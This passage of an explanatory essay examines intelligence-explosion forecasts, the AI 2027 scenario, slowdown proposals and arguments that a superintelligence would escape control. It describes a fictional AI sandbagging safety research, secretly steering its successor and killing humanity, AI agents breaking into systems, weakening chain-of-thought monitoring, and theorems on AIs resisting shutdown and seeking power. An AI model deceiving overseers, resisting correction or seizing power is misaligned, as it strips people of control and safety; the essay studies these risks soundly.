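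Anthropic may also have automated more of its research than DeepMind. But the companies measure progress with different indexes, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models suggests that the choice of data explains part of the gap. The published evidence best fits a moderate speed-up at Anthropic and little or none at DeepMind. Both are far below the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate for full automation.

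### Whether computing power would hold AI researchers back

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share a limited amount of computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how much firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, firms use about 2% more computing power per researcher. If σ is zero, they don't change the mix, just as a taxi company keeps one driver in each car whatever drivers cost.

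The table shows what this means for an intelligence explosion. In it, research effort starts at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and only labour grows.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. An r above 1 is then not enough for an explosion through software alone. Ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

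One estimate of σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, is based on how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could replace computing power easily and an intelligence explosion would be possible.

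But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as their company's biggest training runs. Those runs kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they make the training runs and the experiments cheaper by the same proportion.

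The data don't show which of these answers is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

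The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a company could run a thousand times as many tests, but the number would still be limited. To keep raising that limit, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from less computation.

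There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the advantage carried over to research on the largest models, it would be like having 2.3 times as many computers for experiments. But results on eight benchmark tasks cannot establish that it does, and Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate applies to large models.

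### What data would settle the dispute

The companies hold most of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Several years of such figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one third. Records of how often results from small experiments held up in large training runs would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates to believe. Existing estimates of r use only the cost of training models. A better estimate would also have to include the cost of running them, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford.

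An experiment would be more convincing than any of these records. A company could give similar research teams the same computing power but different numbers of agents, then compare what they discover. If a team with ten times as many agents made hardly any more progress, computing power would be the bottleneck. The company could also keep the number of agents fixed and vary the computing power. The experiment would be expensive because the teams would have to work on problems that matter at full scale, and no company has published one.

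To find out whether progress has already accelerated, outsiders would need a single index of capabilities for all the leading companies, along with each company's staffing and computing power. Even then they would find out late, because, as METR (2026) points out in a July note, faster research shows up in a capabilities trend only after it has produced a better model.

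## The AI 2027 scenario and the proposals to stop short of it

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, told as a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the story. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help build the next. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone, while in the other the company slows down and people stay in control.

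In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says he and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true in full. If a story has twenty independent steps and each is 90% likely, the whole story has a 12% chance of coming true. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence that the general course of events is wrong.

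### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps researchers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 runs experiments almost as well as the best engineers | 3 |
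| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses people at all the thinking in AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 replaces Agent-3 | 50 |

Superintelligence follows in December 2027.

The multipliers for algorithmic progress in "AI 2027" are small compared with the AI workforce behind them. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which "AI 2027" equates with 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and people are still better at choosing them. "AI 2027" also attributes about half of normal AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual pace. The tenfold multiplier for algorithmic progress in June therefore makes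 AI progress as a whole only about five times as fast.

### How OpenBrain discovers the problem

OpenBrain trains its models to be honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it can only reward answers for looking honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance. Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to it.

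The company finds out in September 2027, when Agent-3 is testing Agent-4. Adding random noise to a neural network normally makes it perform worse, but noisy copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research, as if the original had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover more often than its work requires. Each result could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

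In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain, and the story splits at the committee's decision.

### Race and slowdown

In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice. "AI 2027" deliberately avoids giving it the power to talk anyone into anything, and treats an ordinary corporate lobbyist's skills as enough for the plot. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, and people mistake the agreement for a peace settlement. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

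In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, then questions isolated copies about their research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but researchers can now see how. By January 2028 they have used it to develop an aligned successor.

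This slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending, to April 2028. Even so, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. It recovers only because the US government closes the competing American projects and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Talks with China in December 2027 produce nothing.

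The happy ending also depends on researchers solving in two months a problem that nobody has solved so far, and on the model's hidden reasoning being easy to remove. Even then, a committee of executives and officials decides whose orders the AI follows. *AI 2027* does not recommend this path, although it favors slowing down over racing.

### How the model turns trends into dates

AI 2027's forecast for automated coding extends a trend in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 calculates that if doublings kept getting faster, AI could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. The forecast then allows for the gap between METR's tidy test problems and real work.

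AI 2027 calculates the later dates differently. It estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then shortens that time according to the multiplier. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, estimates that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take perhaps five years without AI. In the scenario it takes five months. If the multiplier rises steadily from 4 in March to 10 in June and 25 in August, those months contain 21 + 35 = 56 months of ordinary research, or nearly five years. The arithmetic works, so the dispute is about the five-year estimate and the multipliers, which are both largely judgement.

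In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published the best-known criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Among other things, it criticized the accelerating version of the time-horizon curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months.

The accelerating curve makes the starting point matter very little. Suppose an AI can do 15-minute tasks and needs 15 doublings to reach tasks of about four working years. That takes 60 months with a fixed doubling time of four months, and about 32 with the accelerating curve. Starting from one-second tasks, which are about a thousand times shorter, adds 40 months to the fixed trend but only about five to the accelerating curve. The model's date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

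AI 2027's argument for that shape is that a system able to do everything a person can would have no longest task, so its time horizon should eventually shoot upwards. This is a reasonable argument for acceleration at some point, but it does not show that the acceleration has already begun or that each doubling should be 10% faster than the last.

titotal also pointed out that a widely shared graph did not show a curve from the model. The authors conceded this and replaced the graph in December 2025. In July 2025 they had already revised the model in ways that moved its median date back by a year and a half, while still treating 2027 as a serious possibility.

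### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, notes that this figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies had reached 80% of the prediction. The largest shortfall was in AI's boost to research, which an intelligence explosion depends on and which was only 17% of the prediction. In a reply on the same page, a team member says revenue has since overtaken the prediction.

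AI's boost to research has probably caught up with the scenario too. AI 2027 has AI multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by about 2 by the end of the year. METR's study of Anthropic implies that AI raised the company's overall pace of progress by about 70%. If half of normal progress comes from algorithms, as AI 2027 assumes, the multiplier is 2.4. METR got a lower estimate when it included other companies' models, which gives a multiplier of about 1.6. These figures are rough because METR measured benchmark results rather than algorithms. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up. But the figures put at least one company close to the scenario's schedule.

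"AI 2027" correctly predicted that AI would write most of the code at leading companies and still need managing. Its agents of early 2026 are bad at even simple long tasks, whereas real agents now often finish a day's work. Its political predictions have been less accurate. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but China's leading developers are still separate companies. The scenario dates the first public scandal about a misaligned AI to October 2027, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face more than a year before that.

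### How the authors moved their dates

The 2027 in the title was the year the authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work began but had slipped to 2028 by publication, and that his coauthors' medians were later still. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario".

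The group then adopted a different milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 at the end of 2025 to mid-2028 by April 2026. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and said better evidence had made it somewhat more confident. On November 10 it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

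The forecasters were right to revise their dates when the 2025 data on research speed-ups were disappointing, but a forecast that moves back by a year or more and then forward again is not very precise. A larger problem is that the revisions cover different milestones. An automated coder could arrive on time without the rest of the scenario following, if choosing experiments or finding enough computing power proved harder than writing code.

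Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to hand AI research over completely to AI agents in 2027 or 2028, which is similar to the group's forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. These predictions don't independently confirm the group's, because the forecasters study the same trends and the companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to automating research.

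### What a wider group of researchers expected

Researchers outside this circle have given much later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use them. The combined answers gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

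The survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should not be much later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. People evidently have no settled date in mind when they answer such surveys.

Grace and colleagues ran the survey in October 2023, before AI agents were very useful. Their survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for tasks at 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did. Both questions also include physical work, which an intelligence explosion in software would not need. The survey is good evidence that the AI 2027 timetable was far from a consensus, but weak evidence that the timetable is wrong.

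### Whether anyone would choose to stop

A decision to stop is what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, meaning that people could build the next system but choose not to. In AI 2027, someone has to notice the problem first, and stopping then depends on a memo, a leak and one person's vote, since a 5–5 tie would presumably not have been enough.

A real company might have to decide with even less evidence than OpenBrain's committee had in AI 2027. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. Standard tests have also failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

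Support for some kind of limit has grown quickly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement is short and does not say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would recognise a system that was about to break it.

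In June 2026 Anthropic called for preparations for a coordinated slowdown. The following month, more than 1,200 workers at four AI companies asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the workers' message. The endorsement is remarkable because both companies are trying to automate AI research. But they endorsed developing the tools for a slowdown, which requires little of them, and have not promised to use those tools.

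### How long to wait, and how to enforce it

The proposals differ widely in how long they would delay superintelligence. *AI 2040* is a plan published in July 2026 by the group that wrote the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. The delay would be about 12 years, compared with four months in the slowdown ending.

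Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in November 2025 with a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in monitored facilities. Small groups could not easily get around the training limit, because 16 H100s running at a typical 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach it.

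A limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. If training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as it recently has, a training run using a fixed amount of computation becomes 20 times as effective in about 19 months. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes people who do forbidden research, and provides a secure way to report forbidden results found by accident.

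Chan and colleagues do not call for a fixed delay. They set out three priorities for governments:

1. **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report standard figures on how far they have automated AI research and how fast it is progressing. Independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as bank examiners do.
2. **Be able to steer and slow it.** Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres. They could also require some AI research systems to run on isolated networks.
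3. **Prepare to adapt.** This includes emergency plans for a loss of control, defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and safeguards against governments misusing AI themselves.

The first of these is the easiest to defend, because it would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. It would also supply the evidence that the committee in the scenario lacks. The second is closer to a direct restraint on development, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse it to hold back every company except a favoured one.

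### Verification, defection and the cost of delay

In the story, the talks between the United States and China fail partly because neither country trusts the technical means of checking on the other. Choussat and Khoja reply that no futuristic technology is needed, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would probably work for companies everyone knows about, and very large data centres are also hard to hide. A secret project with fewer chips is harder to find, and a research idea is harder still, because it can be written in a notebook. The draft agreement depends on limits on both computing power and research, but the limit on computing power is much easier to check.

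Governments might also see the access auditors need as an opportunity for spying, because a company's research plans are valuable to its rivals and military AI would be even more sensitive. An agreement has to make cheating slow and risky enough that a country would expect to gain little from it, but it doesn't have to catch every violation. A country that must use few chips to avoid detection has already lost much of the advantage of cheating.

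Defection is a more serious difficulty while there is no agreement. OpenBrain slows down alone and loses its lead within months. Pistillo and colleagues add that holding back means giving up more speed as automation advances. If research has ten stages that take equal time, and automating a stage makes it instantaneous, then automating the first stage raises the pace by 11%, while automating the ninth doubles it. The pressure on a company to remove people from the process is therefore greatest when only a few human steps are left, and those steps may be the ones that keep the process safe.

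This is a reason to prefer a coordinated slowdown to a unilateral one, and to agree on it early. A country that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage has more reason to cheat, and Chan and colleagues warn that it might even attack first.

Postponing superintelligence until 2040 could also mean that people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical treatments forward by years or decades. Existing AI could still help medical researchers during a delay. IFP, a US think tank, argues that a deliberately paced form of automated AI research could still improve AI much faster than today, and that policies should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. Whether a longer delay is justified depends mainly on how likely a superintelligence would be to escape control, and on whether researchers could use the extra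 time to make that less likely.

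## The argument that a superintelligence would escape control

People who want to delay superintelligence mostly rely on an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed before today's language models existed. It goes roughly like this:

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are not reliably the ones its developers intended.
3. Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and to stop people from correcting it.
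4. It is capable enough to succeed.
5. People lose control of it.

Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Whoever gave it that goal wanted a productive factory, but "as many as possible" sets no limit, so the AI's goal differs from the intended one. It could make more paperclips with more metal and energy, and none if someone switched it off, so it has reasons to acquire resources and prevent shutdown. Since it plans much better than people do, it can behave well until nobody is able to stop it, and then turn the planet and everyone on it into paperclips.

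Bostrom chose a trivial goal, making paperclips, to show that the danger does not require malice. He argues in *Superintelligence* that asking for only a million paperclips might not remove the danger, because the AI could never be completely certain it had made a million and might keep using up resources to check the count and make spares. This argument works only if the AI treats any gain in certainty, however tiny, as worth any amount of resources. It takes a further argument to show that an AI would not stop checking at some point, as factory managers do.

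### What training does to goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a careless instruction. They argue that developers cannot choose an AI's goals. A modern AI is a network of billions of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers in whatever direction improves the AI's results. This selects for good behaviour during training, but many different goals could produce that behaviour and then lead to different behaviour once the AI has options it never had in training.

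Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex rather than wanting to spread their genes. Once they had the technology, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from the intended ones in a similarly unpredictable way. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes, as the book does, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

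OpenAI's chief scientist accepts much of their description of training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody can assume it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. He describes two main ways to train an AI to behave well, each with a weakness. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but the result depends on how well training covered the situations the AI later meets. They can also build on the decent attitudes a model picks up from human writing, but enough hard training on very difficult tasks can teach the model to bend those attitudes to get the task done.

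The comparison with evolution is weaker than the description of training. Evolution was unplanned, and nothing in it checked whether humans aimed to spread their genes, while developers can choose the data, test the result and try again. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a related point about chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people can steer many parts of the process that produces AI. This steering has some effect, since Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

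Showing that developers cannot choose an AI's goals exactly also falls well short of showing that those goals will be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would reshape the world to suit its preferences as well as possible, and that very few preferences are best satisfied by a world with living people in it. That is plausible for a system that pursues one preference to its limit, but much less so for a system with many moderate preferences, some of them about people. Nobody knows which kind further training will produce.

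Developers would want to find out before the system became too capable to correct. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. But Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. That supports the claim that developers may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded, which is weaker than the book's claim.

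### Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not automatically correct a bad goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not make it see that it ought to win.

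The opposing view goes back to Immanuel Kant. As the philosopher Vincent Müller describes it, Kantian traditions hold that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are better able to act on it. On this view, a superintelligence would realise that it should not kill people to make paperclips, and would stop. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so on his view an AI could know that its plan was wrong and carry it out anyway. Even if the Kantian view were correct, it would not guarantee human survival. Müller and his fellow philosopher Michael Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and a very moral machine might find them convincing.

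Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection, that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. The orthogonality thesis, however, is true of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. An AI with general intelligence can reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. An AI with only instrumental intelligence resembles a Go program, which deals only with the board, and it poses no threat.

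Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would reach the first two conclusions and not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all of these ideas but would judge them by its existing goal. If the paperclip AI considered protecting ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals would be the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its old goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. The paperclip AI would switch to protecting ecosystems if a stronger AI offered it a permanent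 heap of 10^17 paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, because switching would leave more paperclips.

Häggström seems right that understanding ethics is different from caring about it. A good fraudster understands what victims feel and uses this to deceive them. Similarly, an AI could have general intelligence, including a thorough knowledge of ethics, and still have a terrible goal. The argument therefore does not need to use "intelligence" in two senses.

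When a biologist asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising AI could not recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, he answered that an AI that recognised this would not have been a paperclip maximiser in the first place. This is true by definition, so it cannot show that training produces maximisers. Training might instead produce something more like a person, with several loosely held goals that change on reflection. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could change a superintelligence's mind.

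The orthogonality thesis claims only that any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim that hostile AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown it to be likely. Carlsmith, crediting David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if every combination is possible. The thesis removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to have good goals, but any evidence that its goals will be bad has to come from how developers train AI.

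### Whether most goals call for power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate goals. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, improves itself and gains more resources. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

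Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist of Meta, rejects this argument. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. Intelligence alone does not produce them, so an AI would have them only if someone built them in. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent beings naturally crave power, but Russell's robot needs no such drive. It avoids being switched off because it has a task and can work out that it won't complete the task if it is off.

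A stronger version of LeCun's point is that if engineers can build drives into an AI, they can also build in a willingness to accept correction and give it priority over every task. Whether they can do this reliably depends, again, on training.

#### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten rewards are random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice in 90% of cases. This holds even if the robot has no survival instinct, because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from.

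In this work, power means roughly how well an agent can expect to do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position with a choice of three outcomes has a power of 3/4, and a position with two has a power of 2/3. An appendix proves that an action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be the best one, since gaining power can be a detour.

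Real AI systems do not make perfect decisions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any decision procedure that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing its settings. If power makes more outcomes available, most settings lead to choices that gain or keep it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained AI, provided that the AI optimises the reward it received in training. A trained network may instead have learned habits that earned reward, without aiming at reward.

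The theorems also concern the share of possible goals that favour staying on, but developers do not pick goals at random. Even if that share is 90%, the percentage doesn't matter to a developer who can aim for the other 10%. It also depends on how one counts outcomes. Shutdown is a single outcome only if the robot's goal doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. If the goal concerns its owner's future happiness, shutdown can lead to many different outcomes.

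David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI would improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. For example, an agent that avoids dead ends in a maze keeps its options open, which counts as seeking power in Turner's sense, even though the agent takes nothing from anyone.

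The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of shared means. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices it would tend to make. He found that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later, but that it would have no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. Gallow concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

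These results support the claim that an AI would resist shutdown and changes to its goals more strongly than the claim that it would try to take over the world. How much power an AI would seek probably depends on the scope and timescale of its goal. An AI that has to book a flight within the hour gains nothing by seizing a power station, but one that has to maximise a company's profits over 30 years might gain a lot.

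### Whether intelligence would be enough

A superintelligence with bad goals would still have to overcome human efforts to control it. Bostrom and others point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees through greater intelligence, not greater strength. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but not conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

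Hendrik Luuk's work on research bottlenecks is also relevant to escape because it separates an agent's intelligence from its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Without control, even a brilliant agent has almost no effect, and access to the right switch can let a mediocre agent do enormous harm. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, a highly intelligent agent made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 possible discoveries needed slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents had to wait for permission.

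An agent that is good at breaking into computers may bypass such barriers. Pachocki expects AI agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. Luuk himself describes a "disaster waiting to happen", in which a machine capable of catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorisation check protects it. An AI could then cause the catastrophe without any new science by getting past the check.

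An AI could also get people to work for it, and Carlsmith's examples include payment, persuasion and blackmail. He notes that it could gain much of its power peacefully by selling useful services. Copies of the same AI might also coordinate better than any human organisation. But Carlsmith doesn't think an AI would be certain to succeed. He expects smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. People might contain these and then respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

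This kind of learning from failure works only if the failures are visible and come early enough. An AI with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release because an open attempt to gain power would be too risky, then make the attempt when its chances improved. And if capabilities rose very quickly, people might get fewer warnings than they needed. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore matters even to someone sure that a superintelligence would have bad goals.

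### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restated the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
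| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

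The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual premises. His original figures would also give about 10% if the first two premises were certain (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10). Progress since 2021 has made both of them much more likely. Someone could therefore double the estimate because of AI progress, without becoming more pessimistic about whether AI can be made safe.

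Carlsmith's estimate is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. When he tried low and high values, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Yudkowsky has criticised this way of reasoning as the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give a premise a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to make it look less likely. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate later ones. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars in damage by seeking power, that would be evidence that the world was bad at controlling AI, which should raise the next probability. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, a company might release a dangerous system out of curiosity,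 without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepted the last point, which makes his product a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two. To check for the other biases, he reduced the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak, because he already knew the longer version's result and was trying to be consistent with it. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because very specific visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

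The six premises are more useful for locating disagreements than for calculating a risk. LeCun would put the third premise far below 40%, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put it close to 100%. Raising it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would make the product about 13%. To get near certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to be much more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people could contain the damage.

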